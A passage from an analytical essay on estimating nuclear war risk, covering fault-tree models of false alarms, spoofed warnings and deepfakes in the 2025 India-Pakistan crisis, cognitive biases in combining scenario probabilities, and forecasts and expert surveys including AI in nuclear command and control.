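Suppose also that the opponent responds in kind 20 percent of the time, and that 2 percent of such confrontations end in nuclear use:

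P(nuclear use) = 0.03 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.00012, or 0.012 percent

Anyone who took the first figure as the risk of nuclear war would be wrong by a factor of 250.

High alerts have ended without nuclear use. US forces went to DEFCON 3 or higher, well above normal peacetime readiness, during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. These cases show that the likelihood of a high alert and the likelihood of nuclear war need separate estimates. Three cases are too few to establish that a high alert is unlikely to lead to nuclear use, and the opponent in 2001 was a terrorist group without nuclear weapons.

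### A model of accidental false alarms

The closest existing estimate for this chain of events concerns accidents. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the annual probability that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles because it wrongly believed the other had attacked. Unlike most of the spoofing stories, the calculation extends to a launch.

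They used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use to study accidents at nuclear power plants. It breaks a disaster down into the combinations of failures that could cause it. For each type of false alarm, the calculation has roughly this form:

rate of mistaken launches = rate of false alarms × P(alarm reaches the leader) × P(leader launches)

The rates for all types of alarm are then added together, and the total is converted into a probability for the year:

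P(at least one mistaken launch) = 1 − e^(−total rate)

The United States handles a missile alarm in three stages. When one sensor system reports a possible missile, operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second system agrees, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president decides whether to launch before the incoming missiles land.

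Between 1977 and 1983, the United States had 43 to 255 first-stage alarms a year and either zero or two second-stage alarms a year. No American alarm is known to have reached the third stage. Barrett and colleagues treat the 1983 Petrov incident as a second-stage alarm. They count one Russian alarm as third-stage. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a possible American submarine-launched missile, and Russian leaders decided not to respond.

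A crisis makes the system more sensitive. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries normally need warnings from satellites and radar, but that one of the two may be enough in a crisis. A first-stage alarm could then reach the leader if operators fail to explain it in time. If operators need y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and the leader has w minutes to decide, the probability that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is:

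P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, only 0.3 percent would still be unexplained after 20 minutes, a plausible decision time for a missile launched from another continent. But 42 percent would still be unexplained after 3 minutes, which is more realistic for a missile from a nearby submarine.

The leader's decision is the hardest input to estimate because no leader has ever launched on a false alarm. The *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to Barrett and colleagues' article treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a leader in a crisis, which gives an average of 50 percent. For calmer times, the one relevant case was the Norwegian rocket. The formula used for an event that has not happened in n opportunities gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2), which is one in three for that single case.

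Many readers will doubt that a president would launch on a third of such alarms in peacetime. That figure mainly reflects how little anyone can learn from a single case. If the right figure were one in thirty, the part of the estimate that comes from calm periods would be a tenth as large.

Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with different combinations of inputs. They also tried a version in which leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis:

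| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the interval is 350 times the bottom in the main version and 5,000 times the bottom in the crisis-only version. Experience does little to narrow this range. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch is statistically consistent with an annual probability as high as about 8 percent.

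They recommended paying more attention to ranges and trends than to any single result. Their alarm data were 30 years old, because the US command responsible for warning had stopped publishing them in the mid-1980s. They thought they had probably overestimated the chance of a crisis, since their figure depended heavily on the Cold War. Relations between Washington and Moscow have become much worse since 2013, however. They also left out many ways in which the system could fail, which tends to make the estimate too low.

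### What a deliberate fake would change

Once a false warning has convinced the people who brief a leader, it makes little difference whether sunlight or a hacker caused it, because the leader has the same few minutes to decide how to respond. Measures that give leaders more time should therefore help against both kinds of false warning. In the main version of the model, the median risk falls from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

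A faked warning first requires someone with a motive, the skill to carry it out and a way into a trusted channel. An accidental alarm can come from a faulty sensor that is already part of the warning system, and the United States was having dozens or hundreds of accidental alarms every year. Convincing fakes are therefore less common than accidental alarms.

A spoofer can wait for a crisis, while an accidental false warning is unlikely to happen during one. Barrett and colleagues put the chance of a serious US-Russian crisis at about 2.7 percent a year on average, and assume that it would last about three weeks. The two countries would then be in crisis on roughly one day in 640, yet those days account for about half of the total risk in the main version of their model.

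Barrett and colleagues' model includes nuclear terrorism that one country might mistake for an attack by the other, but it assumes that terrorists strike at random times. In the main version, terrorism causes a median of about six serious false warnings per 10,000 years. In the crisis-only version, the rate is below one in a million years, largely because a terrorist attack would have to coincide with a crisis by chance. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that terrorists might choose when to strike, and that the model may therefore underestimate the danger.

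But if the chance of a serious US-Russian crisis is 2.7 percent a year, a spoofer would wait 37 years on average for one. The wait would be much shorter in South Asia, where India and Pakistan had military confrontations in 2019 and 2025. A spoofer could also try to cause the crisis, as Panda's agent does with its militias, but that step could also fail.

A spoofer can also tailor a fake to what its target expects and send it through several channels at once. This matters because a second sensor protects against accidents mainly by failing for different reasons than the first. Sunlight on clouds, for example, may fool a satellite but will not fool a radar. Suppose a fake has a 10 percent chance of fooling each of two sources. It fools both 1 percent of the time if the outcomes are independent, but 5 percent of the time if a spoofer good enough to fool one has a 50 percent chance of fooling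 the other. But a fabricated video does not make missiles appear on radar, and each extra channel gives the spoofer another chance to make a mistake.

Panda's false expert could be more dangerous than the modest ending suggests. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who said that the US warning command gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. If false intelligence had already convinced analysts that an attack was likely, one faulty sensor could have supplied the second sign.

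At the alarm rates of 1977 to 1983, a three-week crisis would have included between two and fifteen first-stage alarms. A fake that only raised tension could therefore easily have coincided with an accidental false alarm. For nuclear use to follow, operators would still have had to fail to explain that alarm before the deadline, and the president would have had to order a launch. A raised alert is still worth preventing because it makes the next accident more dangerous.

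### Fabricated media in the 2025 India-Pakistan crisis

India and Pakistan fought from 7 to 10 May 2025, after India launched strikes in response to a terrorist attack it blamed on Pakistan. On 8 May a video appeared in which Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to admit that India had shot down two Pakistani JF-17 fighters.

The voice was AI-generated and did not match Chaudhry's lips, as Chatterjee (2025) reported the next day in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*. The footage was real, though accounts differ on its source. The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* traced it to a news conference Chaudhry had just given, while *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, dated it to 2024.

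The most viewed copy that ISD found on X had about 825,000 views by 14 May. Some Indian news outlets, including the Free Press Journal, reported the admission as genuine and later removed their stories, according to Alt News' *News outlets first publish then delete reports based on fake video*.

A false story about the port of Karachi used cruder methods and spread further. One post claiming that the whole port was "in ashes" received two million views, and other users illustrated the claim with footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia. At least ten Indian news channels reported an attack on the port. On 9 May the port's official account announced heavy damage from an Indian strike, an announcement the port later blamed on a hacker. Someone following the news could have seen the same false claim on social media, on television and from an apparently official source, and mistaken the repetition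 for independent confirmation.

These fakes deceived journalists and reached a very large audience. They did not start the fighting, since India's strikes began the day before the Chaudhry video appeared. The two governments announced a ceasefire two days after the video. ISD traced the false claims into national news but did not link them to any military order.

The case is a poor test of the later links because neither fake was a warning. Both described Indian successes. An Indian general who believed them would have had no new reason to fear a Pakistani attack, and Pakistan's commanders knew whether they had lost two jets or a port. A forged report that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear missiles would have been a much harder test. The makers probably wanted to boast or embarrass the other side, as in a later deepfake, reported by Dawn, in which India's army chief seemed to admit losing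 six jets and 250 soldiers.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (2025) takes a more serious view. It states that online disinformation "fed into real-world escalation" by shaping public opinion and diplomatic narratives. This is possible, because an angry public can make it harder for leaders to stop fighting. But false reports of victory could also satisfy the public and make a ceasefire easier to accept. To find out which happened, researchers would need to know what Indian and Pakistani leaders saw during those four days and how it affected their orders.

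## Can many improbable stories add up to a serious risk?

They can. If forty independent routes to nuclear war each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, the combined risk would be about 3.9 percent a year and 33 percent over ten years. A critic could correctly show that each of the forty stories is very unlikely and still overlook the combined risk.

The best argument against dismissing AI-nuclear scenarios one at a time is that the risk of nuclear war covers every way a war could start, including Johnson's flash war, the routes on Panda's list and others that nobody has written down.

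### Forty routes at 1 in 1,000

Both the number of routes and their probability are illustrative. The calculation uses the formula for several independent routes to one event:

P(at least one in a year) = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 percent

P(at least one in ten years) = 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent

Simply adding the forty probabilities gives 4 percent a year, which is slightly too high. Addition is exact only for outcomes that exclude each other. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a man in the next seat on a plane. The probability that he is unmarried is the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. Two routes to war, however, could both occur in the same year, and addition would count that year twice. The correction for two routes is:

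P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The accuracy of the total depends on the estimates that go into it. If the person who chose 1 in 1,000 always overestimates by a factor of ten, the true total is about 0.4 percent a year. Adding more routes would not correct this, because the errors are all in the same direction.

### When routes overlap

Forty published stories may describe far fewer than forty routes. *The Machine Beneath* and Johnson's flash war, for instance, have almost the same plot. If the forty stories were ten routes told four times each, the risk would be about 1 percent a year and 10 percent over ten years.

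Distinct routes may also share a cause. Suppose that none of the forty can happen outside a severe crisis, that such a crisis occurs in one year out of 50, and that each route then has a 5 percent chance. Each still has a probability of 1 in 1,000 in an average year, because 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but the total is much lower:

P(at least one in a year) = 0.02 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percent

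Over ten years this comes to about 16 percent, half the earlier figure. The total falls because the danger is concentrated in a few years, and several routes leading to war in the same year still count as one war. A shared cause that occurs often lowers the total much less. If crises came every second year and each route had a 0.2 percent chance of leading to war in a crisis, the total would be back up to about 3.8 percent a year.

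The shared cause also affects what is worth preventing. In the version with rare crises, closing one of the forty routes would lower the annual risk only from 1.74 to 1.73 percent, while halving the number of crises would halve the risk.

Within a single route, however, a shared cause makes disaster more likely, because it can defeat several safeguards at once. One fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*). If five independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. Adding a one-in-1,000 chance of a fire that disables all five would make that about a hundred times as likely.

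Deliberate attackers complicate the sum further because they choose their method. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that techniques designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, since terrorists can study their options before deciding what to do. Suppose a spoofer appears in 1 percent of years and knows two methods, one with a 10 percent chance of starting a war and the other with an 8 percent chance. Adding the methods gives a risk of 0.18 percent a year, but a spoofer who uses only the better one creates a risk of 0.10 percent. Blocking that method would reduce the risk only to 0.08 percent, because the spoofer would switch to the other.

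### Why "any of many ways" seems unlikely

People tend to overrate the chance that every link in a chain will hold and underrate the chance that at least one of many things will happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, illustrate both errors with an experiment by the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, who offered people bets on drawing marbles from a bag:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
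|---|---|
| Draw one marble from a bag that is 50 percent red, and get red | 50% |
| Draw seven times from a bag that is 90 percent red, replacing the marble each time, and get red every time | 48% |
| Draw seven times from a bag that is 10 percent red, replacing the marble each time, and get red at least once | 52% |

Most people preferred seven reds in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven, even though at least one red in seven was the most likely of the three and seven in a row the least likely.

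Anchoring explains this well. People start from the probability of a single draw, 90 or 10 percent, and don't adjust far enough from it. The chain of seven draws has the same probability as Johnson's seven-step story at 90 percent a step, so someone who finds each step very likely will probably expect the whole story to be likely. Someone who starts from a single route at 1 in 1,000 makes the opposite mistake, and may estimate a total risk far below 39 in 1,000.

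The differences between these bets are small, so a person who picked the wrong one would lose very little. With forty routes, the error can be much larger.

### Causes missing from the diagram

People also fail to allow for causes that a list leaves out. In an experiment first published in 1978, Slovic and colleagues showed students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group saw six main branches plus "all other problems", while two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

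| Cause | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | not shown |
| Starting system | 20% | not shown | 36% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14% | not shown | 34% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5% | not shown | 7% |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% |

In the first pruned tree, "all other problems" also had to cover the starting system, ignition and mischief. It should have risen from 8 percent to 47 percent, but it rose only to 14 percent. In the second, it should have reached 61 percent but reached only 23 percent. The students gave most of the removed branches' share to the named branches that remained.

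Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better. Those who saw the first pruned tree put 22 percent under "all other problems", when the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44 percent. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree than people who knew less, though they still didn't adjust enough.

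The students may have reasonably assumed that a detailed chart included the main causes, which would have given them good reason to keep their estimates for "other" small. This explains the mechanics' answers less well, because they already knew about ignition faults.

In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought that starting failures of all kinds were less likely. This result matters more for nuclear risk. Someone who reads a report about flash wars and spoofing might overestimate their share of the danger and still underestimate the total danger because the report leaves so much out.

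Analysts can roughly estimate how many routes a list has missed by having two teams draw up lists separately, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose each team finds 20 routes and 10 appear on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's routes, which suggests that there are about 40 in total and that 10 are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because analysts who have read the same scenarios will think of the same routes. The method also doesn't show how likely any route is.

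### When a longer list pushes the estimate too high

Listing more routes seems the obvious remedy, but it can make people overestimate the total. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

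P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description into its parts usually increases its support, because each part brings further evidence to mind. Suppose "a nuclear war this decade" has a support of 1 and "no nuclear war" has 19. The judged probability of war is 1/20, or 5 percent. If a questioner replaces the first description with "a war by accident, by deliberate attack or through a third party", its support might rise to 2.4, and the judged probability would rise to about 11 percent even though the actual risk had not changed.

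Unpacking the peaceful outcome has the opposite effect. If a reader thinks about operators explaining a false alarm, leaders waiting for confirmation and rivals using a hotline, the support for "no nuclear war" might double from 19 to 38, and the judged probability of war would fall to under 3 percent. A book of escalation scenarios unpacks only the outcome of war, so balancing it would require an equally detailed book about crises that end quietly.

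*Support Theory* reports that the effect is smaller when people estimate frequencies instead of probabilities, which fits Hertwig and Gigerenzer's results for the Linda problem. The effect also appears in medical diagnosis. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants judged the probabilities of diagnoses, exactly one of which could be correct. Their answers added up to more than 100 percent for all three patients described, and the excess grew when the questionnaire replaced a catch-all option with a list of specific diseases.

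The political psychologist Philip Tetlock found the same problem among experts who used scenarios to think about world politics. In the exercises he describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists imagined in detail how possible futures for Canada, including Quebec's secession, and for Japan could come about. As they imagined each future, they raised its probability without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one.

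The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and are willing to change their minds, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who interpret most events through one big idea. Foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but they could see some merit in every story, and the exercise made their forecasts less accurate.

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow ran a related exercise about the Cuban missile crisis. Experts who considered the possible violent endings separately thought violence had been more likely than did experts who considered violence as a whole. Nobody can check which group was right, because the crisis happened only once.

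David Mandel found a similar result for a danger that people were actively worried about. In the four experiments reported in *Are Risk Assessments of a Terrorist Attack Coherent?* (2005), people gave higher estimates of the risk of a terrorist attack when it was split into subtypes.

The errors can also push totals down. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* cites an earlier experiment in which people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite added up to only about 0.92 on average.

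Another difficulty is that many people who think an event is extremely unlikely will write "1 percent" because it is the smallest number they normally use. If someone did this for forty independent routes that each deserved 0.1 percent a year, the combined probability would be 33 percent a year instead of 3.9 percent. The mistake is easy to miss because each estimate looks modest on its own. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 would not reveal it either, because most AI routes have existed for only a few years.

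### Failure stories that make a system look safe

Detailed scenarios can also make people feel too safe. Suppose the designers of a warning system describe five ways it could cause a war, and correctly calculate that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given year. Together they add up to only 1 in 20,000. The five stories are plausible and seem to be the most likely ways for the system to fail, so a minister who reads them may conclude that the system is very safe.

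But a detailed story is improbable whether or not the system is safe, just as Johnson's war is very unlikely to happen on one particular date, even if the danger is great. To get a meaningful figure, the designers must include every variant of each story and every other kind of failure.

Engineers have often left failures out of their risk estimates that turned out to matter. Slovic and colleagues mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the reactor's problems, partly because of inadequate training and a badly designed control room. Even an accurate calculation would have missed their mistakes if it covered only broken pumps and valves.

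The Teton Dam in Idaho shows why it helps to look at a whole class of events. Its engineers were certain that they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction, but the dam collapsed in 1976. About 1 in 300 new dams failed while their reservoirs were first filling, including failures from causes no engineer had thought of. That rate was a good reason to doubt that the risk was close to zero, although the engineers could not have predicted from it that their own dam would fail.

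Even a careful study can understate its uncertainty. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the probability of a core melt in a nuclear reactor. Three years later, official reviewers praised the study's advances but concluded, "we are certain that the error bands are understated," though they could not say by how much.

A defence ministry could misuse the estimates for Johnson's flash war in the same way. The sceptical reader gave all seven steps a combined probability of 0.04 percent by the end of 2039. An official might quote that number as evidence that AI advisers are safe to connect to NC3, even though it covers only one way they could contribute to a war.

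### The best story and the whole class

If there were forty independent routes, each as likely as Johnson's, the total risk by the end of 2039 would be about 1.5 percent using the sceptical reader's figure and about 60 percent using the worried reader's figure of 2.3 percent per route. Few people would accept a total as high as 60 percent without checking whether the forty routes were really distinct, or whether 2.3 percent was too high for one of them.

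A person can easily overestimate the probability of one story while underestimating the probability of the whole class of events it belongs to. Suppose the best available evidence supported a probability of 0.1 percent for a particular flash war over the next decade, and 10 percent for any nuclear war in which AI plays an important part. A reader who has just read a gripping account of the flash war might estimate 2 percent and 2.5 percent. The first estimate is 20 times too high and the second is four times too low. Showing that the story is far-fetched would correct the first error, but it could make the second one worse if the reader concluded that there was little to worry about.

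Telling which error is larger requires an estimate for both the story and the class, and the class is hard to estimate. In *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, Downes and Hobbs (2017) found that numerical models of nuclear terrorism differ widely in their methods and results. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, went further, warning in a report summarised by the Federation of American Scientists that nobody can validate a predictive model of a rare event that has never occurred.

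JASON did consider one way around the problem, which is to assume that rare disasters lie on a continuum with smaller, more frequent events. On that assumption, it estimated about a 7 percent chance of another attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 over ten years. For AI and nuclear war, the smaller events might be AI-assisted false reports that set forces in motion, like the one about the Chinese ship. This approach includes routes that nobody has described, but JASON cautioned that the continuum might not exist. A hundred harmless false reports may provide very little evidence of what a president would do with one that seemed to show incoming missiles.

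Even without good data, a reader can compare the two estimates. The reader in the example gave 2 percent to one flash war and 2.5 percent to the whole class. These figures are consistent with the conjunction rule, but they leave only 0.5 percent for nuclear wars that involve AI in any other way, including forged warnings, runaway drone swarms and everything that nobody has thought of yet. Unless the reader has a reason to think that one flash war is four times as likely as all of those together, the reader needs to revise at least one estimate.

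## Does breaking a forecast into explicit probabilities make it more accurate?

Giving each step of a forecast its own probability makes people more consistent. It has also made them more accurate in some experiments, but not in others. Nobody has been able to test whether it improves forecasts of nuclear war. So far, using it there has mainly shown how widely experts disagree about the risk, and sometimes which step they disagree about.

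### The procedure

A full stepwise forecast goes like this:

1. Define the end event and set a deadline.
2. List the routes that could lead to it.
3. Put the steps of each route in order.
4. Give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and a range around it.
5. Look for base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before.
6. Multiply along each route, then combine the routes.
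7. Compare the result with a direct estimate of the whole.

The probability assigned to nuclear use can depend greatly on how the term is defined. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras counts any detonation except a test as nuclear use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) also counts a test if it takes place outside the testing country's own territory. A Russian test explosion over international waters would therefore count as nuclear use only under the Carnegie definition.

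Suppose the end event is that the United States or China uses a nuclear weapon against the other by the end of 2039, after leaders act on a false warning from an AI system. One route starts with a crisis over Taiwan. There have been three or four such crises since 1950, depending on whether one includes August 2022, and at that rate the chance of another by the end of 2039 is 40 to 50 percent. There is no comparable record for the later steps, so the forecaster has to guess:

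| Step, given the earlier ones | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis over Taiwan | 0.45 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| A false AI warning convinces leaders | 0.1 | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| They order nuclear use | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |

P(all three) = 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00045, or 0.045 percent

Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.0003 percent, and multiplying the three highest gives 1.8 percent. This range is probably too wide, because the forecaster is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step. Analysts usually get a better range by having a computer draw values at random thousands of times, as Barrett and colleagues did for accidental false alarms.

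If the same forecaster then puts the whole sequence at 1 percent, the two answers differ by a factor of 22, so at least one number needs to change. The stepwise answer isn't necessarily better. The forecaster may have been swayed by a vivid story when making the direct estimate, or may have been too cautious about one of the steps.

### Does it work in experiments?

Tversky and Kahneman found two simple ways to reduce conjunction errors in their question about heart attacks and men over 55. Errors fell when people first estimated how many men were over 55, and when they counted men out of 100 instead of giving percentages:

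| Version of the question | Share who broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating the share of men over 55 | 31% |
| Counts out of 100 men | 25% |
| Counts, after estimating the number of men over 55 | 11% |

A reader can easily apply both changes to a war scenario. They could estimate the chance of a convincing forgery before estimating the chance that a forged warning leads to nuclear war. They could also imagine 1,000 versions of the next decade and estimate how many contain each event.

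Consistent estimates can still be wrong, but some evidence suggests that breaking a forecast into explicit probabilities also improves accuracy. In the experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by way of a related event. For example, to estimate the probability that a city has more than a million people, someone might estimate the probability that it is a national capital, then the probability that it has more than a million people if it is a capital and if it isn't, and combine the three. The stepwise answers were more accurate than the direct ones and changed less when the students took the questionnaire again.

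However, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found in *Divide and Conquer?* that breaking estimates of unknown quantities into parts did not clearly improve accuracy or calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, about 70 percent of the things they consider 70 percent likely happen.

A mathematical analysis, *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, helps to explain why the results vary. It relates the random error in a stepwise estimate to the characteristics of the separate judgments. A simplified example shows the main idea. Suppose someone's direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten, but they can judge each of four steps to within a factor of two. If the errors are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel:

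typical error of the product = 2^√4 = 4

Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. Splitting it into four steps, each typically wrong by a factor of two, gives a product that is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√4 = 4 if the errors are independent. But if each step is typically wrong by a factor of four, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4^√4 = 16, and the direct estimate is better. The direct estimate is also better if all four steps are too low by a factor of two, because the product is then too low by a factor of 16. Splitting a forecast therefore helps when the parts are much easier to judge than the whole and the forecaster does not err in the same direction every time.

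Forecasting tournaments provide stronger evidence that people can put useful numbers on political events. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) notes that from 2011 to 2015 the Good Judgment Project consistently beat its competitors in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. It also cites 2018 research showing that precise forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them into broad ranges similar to "likely" or "unlikely".

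The project used several methods together, including selecting the best forecasters, training them and averaging their answers, so its success doesn't show how much stepwise reasoning contributed. Most of the evidence also comes from questions about events one to six months ahead, while many AI-nuclear scenarios are set years in the future.

Testing forecasts of very rare events is much harder. One forecaster might put the annual chance of nuclear war at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent. A century without nuclear war would have a probability of about 37 percent if the first were right and 90 percent if the second were, so it would favour the lower figure by a factor of only about 2.5.

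### Forecasts of a nuclear strike on London

In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group with a strong record, estimated the risk of staying in London for the next month. Eight forecasters took part, including some from outside the group. Scoblic then published his own estimates in reply:

| Step, given the earlier ones | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
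|---|---|---|
| A NATO-Russia nuclear exchange kills someone in the next month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident has failed to leave | 25% | 70% |
| A resident still in London dies | 78% | 78% |
| **All four steps** | **0.0024%** | **0.037%** |

Scoblic's total is about 15 times as high, though the two sides give nearly the same chance of a nuclear exchange. Most of the gap comes from how likely they think an exchange is to lead to a strike on London. Scoblic objected that putting this at 18 percent implied that, once NATO and Russia had begun using nuclear weapons, there was an 82 percent chance they would stop before London was hit. Strategists have argued since the start of the Cold War about whether leaders could control a nuclear war, with hardly any evidence either way. Scoblic started at 50 percent and moved up, partly because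 a general who had led US nuclear forces said that a major exercise always ended in global nuclear war.

Two of the forecasters replied that not knowing the answer is no reason to say 50 percent. They listed four possible outcomes: a single accident, a war contained in Ukraine, a war contained in Europe and further escalation. They argued that someone with no idea which would happen should give each one 25 percent, and that leaders' fear of retaliation would justify a lower figure for London. Scoblic answered that one could just as easily split a war contained in Ukraine into three outcomes: one battlefield, one region and the whole country. Escalation would then be one of six outcomes, and its probability would fall to 17 percent without any new information about war.

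Breaking the forecast into explicit probabilities revealed that the two sides disagreed about how far leaders could control a nuclear war and how quickly a Londoner would leave. Comparing only the totals would have revealed neither disagreement, though more careful multiplication could not settle the dispute.

Samotsvety's figure also depended heavily on how the group combined the forecasts. The group left out the highest and lowest forecasts and got 24 deaths per million people. With them included, the figure was 3.1 per million. The individual forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 per million.

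Samotsvety made a new forecast in October 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine:

| Step, each within a month of the one before | Probability |
|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 14% |
| **All three steps** | **0.02%** |

As the last step of the procedure, the group directly estimated the chance of a nuclear strike on London in October at 0.066 percent, more than three times the result of the three-step chain. Some difference was reasonable because the direct question also covered a war that began elsewhere. One forecaster thought that most of the danger still came from false alarms, which the chain left out.

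If the published lists keep the seven forecasters in the same order, as they appear to, four of them gave direct estimates 8 to 48 times as high as the product of their own step probabilities. One forecaster's two figures nearly matched, and the remaining two gave direct estimates somewhat below their products. The four with large gaps may have given great weight to routes outside those steps, or they may have set the step probabilities too low, and their comments do not settle which.

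The forecasters also disagreed widely about single steps. Their estimates of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month ranged from 0.1 to 27 percent, and their estimates of the chance of a strike on London after the conflict had spread ranged from 0.2 to 99.85 percent. One forecaster felt able to judge the present situation but worried about the later steps, because nobody knows how governments would behave once someone had used a nuclear weapon. Samotsvety corrected the figures a day after publishing them because it had made an error in combining them.

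### Surveys of experts, and the place of AI

Neither London forecast had a separate step for AI. Williams and colleagues came closer to including one in a 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and Open Nuclear Network. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045:

| Group | Number of people | Median | Middle half of answers |
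|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts' median estimate works out to roughly 0.25 percent a year, and the superforecasters' to 0.05 percent. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take the lower figure seriously, but it comes from forecasting more frequent events with much closer deadlines.

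In a policy question about AI, the survey's participants imagined that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed on a shared way to assess the risks of AI in NC3 and suspended the use of high-risk models there. The median expert thought this would reduce the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 20 percent, and the median superforecaster thought 7 percent.

If the median expert is right, AI in NC3 probably accounts for at least a fifth of the danger, since the policy would be unlikely to remove all of the danger from AI there. It could account for less if the agreement also reduced the danger in other ways, such as by improving relations between the five governments. The question also didn't cover AI risks outside NC3, such as forged videos. 22 percent of the experts expected the policy to make no difference.

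Participants answered between March and August 2024, so the figures do not reflect later advances in AI. An article summarised by the Belfer Center also reports a median of 5 percent among experts, but it appears to use the same survey, so it is not independent support. The forecasting group Swift Centre has since made rapid forecasts during the India-Pakistan and Israel-Iran conflicts, according to a webinar summary by ONN. Swift Centre breaks a conflict into earlier warning events and can report within 12 hours. Such forecasts may be more useful during a crisis than a figure for 2045, and observers can soon check whether the warning events happened.

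Older estimates vary just as widely. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) reports that answers to the 2005 Lugar poll ranged from 0 to 100 percent, so the average of 29 percent hides wide disagreement. Even people who managed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at no more than 1 in 100.

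Scouras also noticed that people's intuitive estimates tend to be either 1 percent or 50 percent. This suggests that many people can tell "very unlikely" from "could go either way" but can make few finer distinctions. Asking them for the probability of each of six steps won't necessarily produce better information if they answer with one of those two numbers each time.

### A disagreement of twenty orders of magnitude

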